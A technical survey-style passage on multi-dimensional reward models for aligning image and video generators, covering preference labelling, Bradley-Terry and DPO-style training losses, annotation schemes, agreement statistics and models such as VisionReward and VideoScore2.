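# Multi-dimensional reward models for aligning image and video generators with human preferences

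## Background: generators, preference data and reward models

A reward model for image or video generation takes a text prompt and a generated image or video and returns a score, which is meant to be higher for outputs that people prefer. Developers use the score to pick the best of several outputs and to train the generator, the model that makes the images or videos. The reward models of 2023 returned a single score, whereas a multi-dimensional reward model returns one for each dimension of quality, such as text alignment (how well the output matches its prompt) and motion quality (how smooth, stable and plausible the movement is).

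Suppose a prompt asks for a woman who picks up a cup, drinks from it and sets it down. Video A shows all three actions, but her arm jerks from one position to the next. Video B is smooth, but she never sets the cup down. An annotator records "A is better". The annotator may have chosen A because B leaves out an action, or may not have noticed that and simply liked the lighting in A. The label is the same in both cases, and a training method that uses only the label will push the generator towards everything in A, including the jerky arm movement.

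### Noise, velocity and the training loss

Most current generators learn by undoing noise. Training starts from a real image or clip $x_0$, usually compressed into a smaller array of numbers, and mixes random noise into it. The amount of noise depends on a time $t$. In a diffusion model the network receives the noisy version $x_t$, the time and the prompt, and predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the mixture. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

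$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over training examples, noise samples and times. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

Many newer models use rectified flow instead. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers adjust video generators after their main training, describes it as a common training objective for today's large systems. Rectified flow mixes data and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $x_0$ is the original data and $x_1$ is the noise. The network predicts the velocity along that line, $v = x_1 - x_0$. For example, if a single value in the original is 0.8, the noise value is −0.4 and $t = 0.25$, then the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity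 is −1.2. Subtracting a quarter of the velocity from 0.5 gives 0.8 again, so a network that predicts the velocity correctly can recover the original.

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) shows that under rectified flow, the squared error in the noise equals $(1-t)^2$ times the squared error in the velocity. A preference method built for noise prediction can therefore be adapted to velocity prediction by changing the weighting, though the choice of weighting matters.

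Neither loss includes a term for what people like. A generator that minimises either one learns to imitate its training data, and Li and colleagues point out that for video this means imitating the average web clip, which is often blurred or nearly static. Generators therefore go through a second stage of training, on human judgements.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference data usually consists of pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with a label for the one that somebody preferred. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the pairs in *Pick-a-Pic* through a public web application. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. In a pilot, showing two images with the option of a tie led to better agreement between raters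 and kept users more engaged than showing four images, or two images without that option. The paper's experiments used a version of the dataset with 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users.

To turn such choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It gives each output a score $r$ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

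$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that people prefer A is 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every output's score doesn't change it.

Training a reward model adjusts its weights to make the human choices more likely under this formula. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator picked A and 1.17 if the annotator picked B. Picking B also produces a correction to the score difference that is more than twice as large. Plain Bradley-Terry does not allow for ties, but a later extension does.

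In the example of the woman with the cup, suppose the score is the sum of a text-alignment part and a motion part. A difference of 0.8 could come from +1.5 on text alignment and −0.7 on motion, which fits the two videos. It could also come from +0.3 and +0.5, in which case A would be better on both. The formula gives 0.69 either way, so the loss is the same. Over many thousands of pairs, a model can partly learn how each quality affects the score, because some pairs differ mainly in one quality. But few real pairs are like this. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, observe that two images for one prompt often differ in style, visible flaws and fidelity to the prompt at the same time. A reward model can then reach high preference accuracy (the share of pairs on which its preference matches the human label) by scoring visual appeal.

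### From preferences to a changed generator

Training on preferences usually starts from one objective. For prompts $c$ and outputs $x$, the generator $p_\theta$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,c)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second penalises the generator for moving away from the original model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Some penalty of this kind is needed because training can raise a generator's score while people find its outputs worse, a failure known as over-optimisation or reward hacking.

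Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises this objective without running a reward model during training. The generator that maximises the objective gives each output the original model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of $p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}}$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. When this expression is substituted into the Bradley-Terry model, the constant cancels because both outputs share a prompt. The resulting loss uses only preference pairs as training data.

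For diffusion models there is an obstacle, since nobody can readily compute the probability that such a model gives to a finished image. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced, uses denoising errors in its place. Roughly, a model that predicts the noise in a noisy copy of an image more accurately is one that makes the image more probable. With $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser, write $e_\theta^w = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t)\|^2$ for the error of the model in training on the winner, and $e_{\text{ref}}^w$ for the error of the frozen original on the same noisy input. The loss, in the form that Liu and colleagues give, is

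$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Big[(e_\theta^w - e_{\text{ref}}^w) - (e_\theta^l - e_{\text{ref}}^l)\Big]\right)$$

The first bracketed difference is the change in the model's error at denoising the winner, compared with the original model, so a negative value means improvement. The second is the same measurement for the loser. Training lowers the first difference minus the second, which pushes the model to improve more on the winner than on the loser. The minus sign turns a low value into a high probability, $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve again, and the logarithm makes the loss large when the model has the pair the wrong way round. The factor $\beta$ scales these changes in error. With a large $\beta$, a small departure from the original model is enough to make the loss small, and further training changes the model less and less. The loss is averaged over pairs,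 noise samples and times.

At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the bracket is zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the error on the winner then falls by 0.04 and the error on the loser rises by 0.03, the bracket is −0.07, and with $\beta/2 = 10$ the loss drops to 0.40. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would drop by the same amount if the winner's error *rose* by 0.01 and the loser's by 0.08. The formula also treats the winner as a whole, so if video A won despite its jerking arm, the model learns to denoise the jerking arm too. This is the problem of confounded preferences, labels that mix several qualities so that the winner may be worse on some of them.

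For rectified flow, the noise errors become velocity errors and $\beta$ becomes $\beta(1-t)^2$, by the relation given earlier. Liu and colleagues found that this version aligned the generator less well, with reward hacking and visual artefacts. The penalty nearly vanishes at high noise levels, so the model adapts mostly there. They replaced the varying factor with a constant, which made training steadier.

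Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores the generator's outputs throughout training. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of outputs, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. Four videos with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.5, so their advantages are −0.3, −0.1, 0 and +0.4. The method treats every denoising step as an action with a probability. It raises the probability of the steps that led to the fourth video and lowers it for the first two in proportion to their shortfall, while the third has no effect in either direction. A KL penalty keeps the generator close to the original model, as in the objective above. Much of the image and video work uses learned rewards, although Li and colleagues present GRPO as a way to avoid them by using scores that a program can verify. According to *HPSv3++* (2026), a paper on a recent reward model,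 the visual versions Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both depend on a frozen reward model for their training signal. Any bias in that model directly affects the advantages.

### The single-score reward models of 2023

Three reward models for images appeared within about three months in 2023, and researchers still compare new models with them. Before then, researchers mostly compared generators by FID, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones and ignores the prompts. Another common measure was the similarity score from CLIP, a network that maps images and text into a shared space. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ranked six generators by hand and found that their ranking had a correlation of 0.09 with the FID ranking and 0.60 with the CLIP ranking. Their reward model reproduced the human ranking exactly, although six generators is a small test.

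ImageReward was trained on 136,892 compared pairs of images from 8,878 prompts. Annotators first rated each image on text alignment, fidelity and overall quality, on seven-point scales, and then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. The model learned from the rankings, not the separate ratings. Annotators were instructed that an image with higher fidelity and less harmful content should in most cases rank above one that matched the prompt better, unless the second matched clearly better and had only slight faults otherwise. Even with these rules, two annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, about the same as the reward model's accuracy of 65.1%.

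PickScore is a version of CLIP that Kirstain and colleagues trained on the Pick-a-Pic choices. It scores an image by how well its vector matches the prompt's vector. The training loss compares the two images through a softmax, which for two items is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model, and a tie gives each image a target of one half. PickScore reached 70.5% on held-out choices, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, which scores above 50% because the measure gives half a point for some ties. Kirstain and colleagues call this performance superhuman, but the comparison favours the model more than that word suggests. The experts were friends and colleagues of the team, and they judged images for prompts that strangers had written with their own intentions in mind. The team also noticed that PickScore often ranked the more attractive image above the one that CLIP ranked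 higher, at times even when it matched the prompt less well.

HPSv2 is another fine-tuned CLIP. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) gathered 798,090 choices from 57 hired workers. The images came from nine generators, whereas earlier collections had relied mainly on Stable Diffusion and its variants. The instructions to workers are even blunter than ImageReward's about conflicts between beauty and accuracy. An image that is more attractive and has higher image fidelity ranks first, even when the other fits the prompt better. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the guide ranks an image with elf ears in place of the horns above one that is blurred and badly malformed.

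This rule is defensible, since most people would probably rather have the cat with elf ears. But a label made under it means something different from a label by a Pick-a-Pic user, who weighed the two qualities without such instructions. The preference labels in the two datasets don't record this difference.

The accuracies below come from *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), except for the last column. For that column, Su and colleagues tested each model on WhatsUp, a set of questions about where objects are in a picture. They checked whether the model scored the correct description higher than a wrong one for the same image, so the image's beauty could not affect which scored higher. Chance is 50%.

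| Reward model | Base network | Comparisons in its dataset | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test (newer generators) | WhatsUp (positions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% | 52.0% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% | 50.6% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% | 50.0% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% | 85.9% |

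All three 2023 models score close to chance on positions. They are much better at detecting an object or attribute that a false caption adds, with 82% to 96% correct. So they do use the prompt, but they seem to capture what is in an image far better than how it is arranged.

### What replaced them

The main change, shown in the last row of the table, is that newer reward models mostly start from a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. The 2023 models started from CLIP or the similar image-and-text encoder BLIP. Ma and colleagues separated the effect of the base network from that of the data by training different networks under the same conditions. On their test of newer images, CLIP reached 63.5%, a two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, and the seven-billion version reached 76.9%. Most of the gain came with the larger network, and their refinement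 of the loss added less than a point.

Even with a stronger base model, training on preferences can erode the base's abilities. Su and colleagues report that an untuned Qwen2.5-VL scores 97.0% on the position test, 11 points above HPSv3. They treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's base, but Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The effect still looks real, because Su and colleagues also fine-tuned a third network on ImageReward's data and found that its visual understanding fell, even when they updated only a small part of the weights.

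Other replacements differ more from the 2023 design. *DiT-Reward* (2026) takes its features from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and follows the HPSv3 training recipe. *HPSv3++* changes the labels by having annotators judge text fidelity and aesthetic quality separately, which produced about 95,000 pairs for text fidelity and 117,000 for aesthetic quality. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses the older PickScore and HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, among its rewards.

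### Two complaints about a single score

HPSv3 is more accurate than its predecessors, but it still returns one number. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue for several. Jiazheng Xu, the first author, had also led the work on ImageReward. The team objects to existing reward models on two grounds.

One problem is that the trade-offs are opaque. Every overall score weighs text alignment against beauty and visible flaws, but users cannot inspect the weights. The 2023 annotation guides show that the dataset builders knew about this conflict and wrote rules for it, but users cannot read those rules from the score. Nor can they safely infer the score's behaviour from the guide. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark for how closely images follow prompts, describes ImageReward as leaning more towards text alignment than PickScore does, although ImageReward's annotators were told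 to put alignment behind fidelity in most cases. Someone training a generator therefore cannot tell from a rising reward alone whether the images match their prompts better or have merely become prettier.

The other complaint is that an image reward model can score a video only frame by frame, and the average score stays the same if the frames are shuffled. The jerking arm in video A may look fine in every frame, so a smooth clip and a broken one can get similar scores. Training on those scores therefore doesn't push a generator toward better motion.

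How much this reduces accuracy depends on the test. On the video part of MonetBench, a test set that the VisionReward team built, PickScore matches human preferences on 61.6% of pairs and VisionReward on 72.1%, excluding ties. On GenAI-Bench, an outside test, PickScore is slightly ahead, at 75.4% against 74.4%. A model trained only on still images can evidently do well on some video comparisons, presumably those where the better clip also has the better frames.

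## Choosing the dimensions and collecting human judgements

A team that wants several scores has to choose which qualities to score and have people judge each one separately. ImageReward's annotators already did this in 2023, and from 2024 several teams began to train on such judgements.

### Five ways to divide a preference

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MPS, which scores images on aesthetics, detail quality and semantic alignment. Annotators also gave a separate overall assessment, so the overall score is not an average of the other three. For video, *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses five dimensions, chosen after looking at earlier video benchmarks. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cut these to three. VideoReward, from Liu and colleagues, uses a different set of three.

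VisionReward divides preference much more finely. Xu and colleagues use 5 dimensions and 18 sub-dimensions for images, and 9 dimensions and 20 sub-dimensions for video. They divide the sub-dimensions further into yes-or-no checklist questions, each covering one degree of one quality. The table gives the number of questions in brackets.

| Scheme | Dimensions | What it leaves out or folds together |
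|---|---|---|
| MPS (images) | Aesthetics, detail quality, semantic alignment, overall | No safety. Malformed hands and faces count under detail, along with texture and lighting |
| VideoScore | Visual quality, temporal consistency, dynamic degree, text alignment, factual consistency | No composition or safety |
| VideoReward | Visual quality, motion quality, text alignment | Physics and dynamic degree fall under motion quality, safety under visual quality |
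| VideoScore2 | Visual quality, text alignment, physical and common-sense consistency | No dynamic degree or safety. Temporal consistency falls under visual quality |
| VisionReward, images | Alignment (1), composition (13), quality (14), fidelity (25), safety and emotion (8) | Annotators do not judge alignment |
| VisionReward, video | Alignment (4), composition (2), quality (14), fidelity (9), safety (4), stability (12), dynamic (8), physics (4), preservation of shapes (7) | One alignment judgement covers objects, actions, style and everything else in the prompt |

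None of the video schemes scores sound. VisionReward's image version has little coverage of alignment, since only one of its 61 questions is about whether the picture matches the user's request, and the other 60 are about the picture itself. An existing model called VQAScore, which estimates whether an image shows what a text describes, answers the alignment question.

The schemes differ most on dynamic degree, the amount of movement in a video. He and colleagues removed it from VideoScore2 because it depends mostly on the prompt. A video of a football match should have far more movement than one of a sleeping cat, so a rater who scores movement alone marks the cat video down for following the prompt. Without this dimension, raters have to penalise missing movement under text alignment. This works for the woman with the cup, whose prompt lists three actions, but less well for a prompt like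 "a harbour at dawn", because a frozen frame contains everything the prompt mentions.

VideoReward's guidelines give a largely static video a low motion score. That single score covers both how much moves and how well it moves, so a nearly still clip can get the same score as a jerky one. VisionReward separates the two, but in its data the answers about the amount of movement have almost no correlation with which video people prefer.

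### From a graded option to yes-or-no answers

For each sub-dimension, VisionReward's annotators pick one option from an ordered list, and a fixed rule converts that choice into yes-or-no answers to the checklist questions. The list for image clarity has five options, from "very clear" to "completely blurry". Each boundary between neighbouring options becomes one question, so five options give four questions. The answer is yes if the image's option lies above the boundary and no if it lies below.

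| Option picked | Is it very clear? | Is it clear? | Does it avoid being blurry? | Does it avoid being completely blurry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very clear | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clear | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary | no | no | yes | yes |
| Blurry | no | no | no | yes |
| Completely blurry | no | no | no | no |

Each question is worded so that yes is the better answer, and the number of yeses identifies the original option, so the conversion loses no information. The advantage of separate questions is that each step can have its own weight. A plain 1–5 rating treats the step from "blurry" to "ordinary" as equal to the step from "clear" to "very clear".

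The conversion also increases the number of answers in the dataset. Xu and colleagues report 3 million answers for 48,000 images and 2 million for 33,000 videos. Annotators make about 17 choices from option lists for each image and 20 for each video, so the 5 million answers come from roughly 1.5 million human decisions.

Some sub-dimensions don't apply to every image. The list for hands therefore has a sixth option, "no human hands", and a fifth question, which asks whether there are any hands. VisionReward masks the questions about hand quality, which means that it evaluates them only if the image contains hands. Without masking, a picture of a mountain would lose points for hands that nobody requested if every answer defaulted to "no". Defaulting to "yes" would give the picture full marks for hands, and a generator could then raise its score by hiding them. VisionReward also masks questions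 about faces, bodies, backgrounds and lighting in images.

VisionReward's final score is a weighted sum over the yes answers, so a question skipped by the mask adds nothing, just as a "no" would. The comparison with the mountain image is fair only if the calculation drops the hand questions for both images.

### Ratings, choices and comments

A rating is one person's score for one video. For VideoScore, raters scored each dimension 1, 2 or 3. Expert raters then reviewed the videos that had a 3 on every dimension and raised some of the scores to 4, meaning "perfect". The team also added 4,000 real clips and gave them a 4 on every dimension without having anyone rate them.

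VideoReward's annotators compared two videos for the same prompt and chose "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" separately for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. The same people also rated every video from 1 to 5, so the two kinds of label can be compared directly. Liu and colleagues found that annotators could often tell which of two videos was better even when both had the same rating, and that reward models trained on the pairwise choices were more accurate than those trained on the ratings.

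However, choices take more work to collect. *Video-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for video generators, notes that ranking $N$ outputs takes $N$ ratings but $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons. The ten videos that VideoScore2's annotators saw for each prompt would need 10 ratings or 45 comparisons. VideoReward's dataset has about seven videos and eleven labelled pairs per prompt, roughly half of the possible pairs. People also tend to favour whichever option they see first. *WorldReward* (2026), a reward model for videos in which the user controls the camera, addresses a similar bias in its training data by swapping the two candidates in some examples and rewriting the annotations to match.

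Some teams collect ratings and convert them into choices. For MPS, three annotators rated both images in each pair from 1 to 5. Each annotator's higher rating became a 1 and the lower a 0, equal ratings became 0.5 each, and the final label was the average across the three annotators. This conversion records which image each annotator preferred, but not how strongly. Suppose the three annotators rate image A 5, 3 and 3, and image B 1, 3 and 4. A's converted scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.5, the same label that three ties would produce, even though A's mean rating is a full point higher than B's.

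*Reward Lightning* (2026), which describes a method for fast video generation, uses a longer set of rules. Five professional annotators rate both videos in a pair from 1 to 3 on motion, alignment and visual quality, and the rules convert these ratings into a win, a tie or a loss. For certain kinds of pair, a real video automatically beats a generated one, and a video made in many denoising steps automatically beats one made in few. These assumptions are usually correct, but the resulting labels don't reflect what a person saw in the videos.

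For VideoScore2, annotators rate each dimension with an integer from 1 to 5 and give their reason in a short comment, such as "Low resolution, brightness is unstable". A language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then receives sampled frames and the comments but not the scores, writes a full explanation and gives its own scores. If its score is within one point of the human's, the dataset keeps the human score. If they are two points apart, the dataset stores the average. If any dimension differs by three or more points, the model tries again, up to three times.

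He and colleagues report that, across 14,853 scores, the model matched the human exactly on 32%, differed by one point on 52%, by two on 14% and by three or more on 3%. About one score in seven was therefore a candidate for averaging with the model's score, so calling the whole dataset human-annotated slightly overstates the human contribution. A second language model then edits the explanation to fit the final score, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". The explanations are useful as training text but weaker evidence of why a person chose a particular score.

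### Dataset sizes and annotator agreement

| Dataset for | Size | Source | Checks on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 918,315 pairs from 607,541 images | 9 generators | Three annotators per pair; inspectors re-examined 20% |
| VideoScore | 37,600 videos | 11 generators, plus real clips | Pilot rounds; random checks on 20 raters |
| VideoReward | 182,000 triplets of a prompt and two videos | 12 generators | Three annotators per triplet; a reviewer settled disagreements |
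| VideoScore2 | 27,168 videos | More than 20 generators | Pilot rounds; spot checks on 10–20% of the work of 15 annotators |
| VisionReward, images | 48,000 images | ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 data | Training and selection of annotators; over ten examples per judgement |
| VisionReward, video | 33,000 videos | 3 generators, plus real clips | As for images |

The agreement figures are harder to compare than the sizes. VisionReward's annotators gave consistent answers 89.29% of the time on images and 89.33% on videos, but these percentages measure agreement on yes-or-no questions. If one person calls an image "clear" and another calls it "ordinary", they still agree on three of the four questions. Many questions also have one answer that is much more common than the other. Almost no image is completely blurry, for example, so even careless annotators would mostly agree on that question.

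Other teams use statistics that correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa are both 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance. VideoScore2 measured alpha in two trials of 30 videos each. It was 0.92 and 0.91 for visual quality, 0.83 and 0.78 for text alignment, and 0.83 and 0.81 for physical consistency. All the annotators were within one point of each other on 80% to 97% of the videos, depending on the dimension and trial. These values are high, but the samples are small, and the dataset's design probably raises them. Each batch of ten videos mixes weak early generators with strong recent ones, and people agree more easily on large differences.

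The agreement figures for the original VideoScore are much less reassuring. In a first trial of 30 videos, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.49. In a second trial of 100 videos, it was 0.57 for dynamic degree and 0.56 for temporal consistency, but only 0.13 for text alignment, 0.09 for visual quality and −0.09 for factual consistency. He et al. describe values around 0.4 or 0.5 as high enough to proceed, which fits the first trial better than the second.

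Kappa can fall below zero even when raters are careful. The raters' scores for factual consistency matched 73% of the time. If kappa was calculated from that match rate, the agreement expected by chance was about 75%, as happens when roughly 85% of the ratings are the same number. The trial may have contained too little variety to measure agreement, in which case it also provides no evidence that the labels are good.

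Dynamic degree, the dimension that VideoScore2 later dropped, had the best agreement in the second trial. People agree on how much a video moves because movement is easy to see, but their agreement doesn't make it a measure of quality.

*Video-Bench* reports the most detailed agreement figures, covering nine dimensions, with ten annotators and four human scores per video. Agreement, measured by alpha, averages 0.52. It is highest for the technical quality of the frames (0.63) and lowest for whether the actions (0.37) and the scene (0.42) match the prompt. *Video-Bench* attributes the low agreement to annotators giving high scores to good-looking videos that don't match the prompt. This is plausible, and would mean that how a video looks can affect scores for prompt match even when the two are asked about separately. But four of the five prompt-related dimensions use a three-point scale, on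 which most generators score near the top, and this can also lower alpha.

Teams also differ in what they do when annotators disagree. MPS averages their judgements. VideoReward sends the pair to a reviewer, whose verdict becomes the label. *Through the PRISM* (2026), a paper on scoring videos from the internal states of a video generator, has three annotators label each pair and uses a conservative filter instead of a majority vote, which leaves 26,391 training pairs. Filtering gives cleaner labels, but it is likely to remove the close pairs, so the reward model trains on fewer of the cases that are hardest to judge. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) points out that a single annotator labelled each pair in HPDv2, so that dataset has no record of disagreement.

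### Few dimensions or many

Using more dimensions does not necessarily increase the total annotation work. VideoReward asked a few broad questions and had several people answer each one. Three annotators judged each of its 182,000 triplets on three dimensions, which required about 1.6 million choices, not counting the ratings. VisionReward asked many narrow questions, and its images and videos together required about 1.5 million choices.

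Most images and videos are ordinary on most qualities, so many of the yes-or-no answers are the same. Xu and colleagues therefore balanced the yes and no answers for each question, which left 97,680 image answers and 89,473 video answers for training, less than 4% of the 5 million collected.

Dimensions can overlap whether the list is long or short. MPS's annotators consider clarity under aesthetics and a blurry overall view under detail quality, so a soft-focus image can lose on both. VideoScore2's checklist lists distortions under both visual quality and physical consistency, so a distorted hand lowers both scores and makes the two dimensions look more related than they are. VisionReward asks finer questions, but the answers still correlate so strongly that some questions received negative weights even though a yes goes with higher preference. The team had to correct this.

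*ReWorld* (2026), a reward model for videos of robots carrying out tasks, addresses overlap between dimensions when it selects training pairs. A vision-language model scores every video on physics, task, embodiment and visual quality. The method then pairs videos of the same task whose scores differ by more than a set threshold on one dimension and by less than a second, smaller threshold on all the others. For example, a pair that differs by two points on physics and by at most half a point elsewhere could become a training example for physics alone. The weakness is the reliance on the vision-language model's scores. If its physics score rises whenever a video looks good, the pairs isolate physics less well than the scores suggest.

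People should agree more on narrow questions, since "Are there serious errors in the hands?" leaves less room for taste than "Is the visual quality good?". The published agreement figures can't confirm this, because the teams used different statistics on different videos. In *Video-Bench*, people agreed less about whether the action was right than about aesthetic quality, even though the question about action is narrower.

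The best reason to ask many questions is to diagnose what went wrong. For the video of the woman with the jerking arm, VideoReward would return a low motion score. VisionReward could also show that the camera was steady, the arm kept its shape and only the movement was not smooth, which gives a developer a specific problem to fix. Xu and colleagues also found that their predictions of human preference became more accurate as they used more questions. This supports asking detailed questions, but developers don't have to train a generator on 64 separate numbers. VisionReward itself adds the answers up into scores for each dimension.

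### Why preference labels age

Most of VideoScore's clips last two or three seconds, and many have a resolution of 256×256 or 512×512. Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on such clips can miss fine detail and long-range movement, and can penalize glitches that newer generators rarely produce. Six of the twelve generators in their own dataset date from before or around the announcement of Sora in early 2024, and the newest, Kling 1.5, is from that September. Generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so the same argument now applies to VideoReward.

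The question "Is it not completely blurry?" separates two videos only if one gets a yes and the other a no. That happens in 50% of random pairs if half of all videos pass, but in only about 2% if 99% pass. The old answers are still correct, but at that point the question rarely helps to choose between two outputs.

Ratings also become outdated because people expect more of a top-scoring video as generators improve. VideoScore2's guidelines reserve a 5 in visual quality for videos that look almost like real footage, and its best tier of generators includes the original Sora, Kling 1.6 and CogVideoX-1.5. Someone used to the videos of late 2026 would probably give some of these generators' videos lower scores than the original raters did. Pairwise choices have no fixed scale, but choices between flickering clips are little help in predicting which of two clean clips people would prefer.

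ImageReward's accuracy is about 15 points lower on the newer HPDv3 test than on the older HPDv2 test, but HPSv3, which was trained on newer images, also drops by 8.5 points. The newer pairs are evidently harder for both models, so the age of ImageReward's training data explains at most part of its drop. Newer training data can also be a poor match for the output of older generators. Liu and colleagues used only VideoReward's text-alignment score on GenAI-Bench because the benchmark's clips, which come mostly from early generators, differed too much from the training data in visual quality and motion.

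The *FIRM-Video* (2026) dataset has about 90,000 annotations on 29,348 videos, including some from Sora 2 and Veo 3. Scores for instruction following and coherence vary widely, while scores for perceptual quality are mostly high. *FIRM-Video* attributes this to current generators, which usually produce acceptable pictures. However, the scores are weaker evidence about current generators than they seem, because about nine-tenths of the videos come from VideoScore2's older dataset.

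One remedy is to keep collecting judgements. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses about 5 million votes cast through the public Arena Leaderboard between April 2025 and June 2026, comparing pairs of images from more than 100 generators. No dataset with separate dimensions is nearly as large or as recent. But each vote is a single overall choice, and the resulting reward model doesn't explicitly check whether the image follows the prompt. The method therefore adds separate scores for requested content that is present and for unwanted additions.

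*HPSv3++* takes its new labels from a frontier image generator, with 185,000 prompts and over 1.1 million images. It also gives the reward model information about the generator's capability and training progress, so that one model can judge weak and strong generators by different standards. *PosterReward* (2026), which covers posters and other graphic design, collects preferences from AI models instead because human annotation is slow. Such labels are quick to renew, but they miss whatever the judging model fails to detect.

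### Preferences outside a fixed list

Several 2026 datasets add dimensions for tasks that older schemes did not cover. *VA-Judger* (2026) collects human preferences for video with sound. Its prompts come from about 10,000 real clips of dialogue, narration, music and other scenes. Some pairs come from the same generator with different random seeds, which makes the differences smaller and harder to judge. *WorldReward* replaces text alignment with action consistency (whether the view follows the user's camera commands) and keeps "tie" as an explicit label. For *TASTE* (2026), designers judged AI-generated graphic design on several dimensions.

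All of these still assume that one answer per dimension is right for everybody. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) drops that assumption and records who gave each rating. Its dataset holds 75,000 ratings of 5,000 images by 205 people, about 15 per image. A model can then learn that one person likes an image that another dislikes, which an average would hide. *ImageGem* (2025) instead uses logs of how 57,000 users interacted with 242,000 customised image generators. These logs capture real behaviour on a large scale, but they don't record why somebody chose a particular model.

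*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lets the annotator write the criterion. Each example consists of a prompt, two outputs, a criterion in plain language and the winner under that criterion. One prompt is for a 3D sword with a green and brown handle. The second sword wins if the criterion is that the two colours on the handle are clearly distinguishable, but the first wins if the criterion is that the textures follow the sword's contours smoothly. Both results are valid, and a single preference label would have hidden the disagreement.

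Free-form criteria take a lot of work to check. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of their examples because the criterion was invalid, then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. That left 3,725 pairs for nine tasks, which cover text and audio as well as images and video. Three doctoral students in computer science wrote the criteria, so they reflect a narrow range of tastes even though their wording was unrestricted.

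## Training a model to score each dimension

A reward model can learn from annotators' ratings, choices, yes-or-no answers or comments. Published models differ in what they output and in the loss function they are trained to minimize. All the models in the table start from a vision-language model, except MPS, which uses CLIP.

| Reward model | Output | Labels it learns from | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
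| MPS | A score for whichever dimension the user names | Choices, with one half for a tie | Bradley-Terry |
| VideoScore | Five numbers | Ratings | Squared error |
| VideoReward | Three numbers | Choices, including ties | Bradley-Terry with ties |
| VisionReward | Yes or no to each checklist question | Yes-or-no answers | Predicting the answer |
| VideoScore2 | A written analysis, then three scores | Ratings and explanations | Predicting the text, then GRPO |
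| FIRM-Video-8B | A written analysis and a score for each dimension | Analyses and scores from other AI models | Predicting the text |

### MPS: a mask over the prompt

An MPS user specifies a dimension with a list of words. The aesthetics list has seven words, including "light", "color" and "artistry". The detail quality list has eight, including "hands" and "texture", and the semantic alignment list has five, including "quantity" and "position". The overall score uses all twenty words.

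CLIP turns the image into vectors for its patches and the prompt into vectors for its words. PickScore compares one summary vector from each side, but MPS combines the full sets through cross-attention, in which every patch collects information from the words:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

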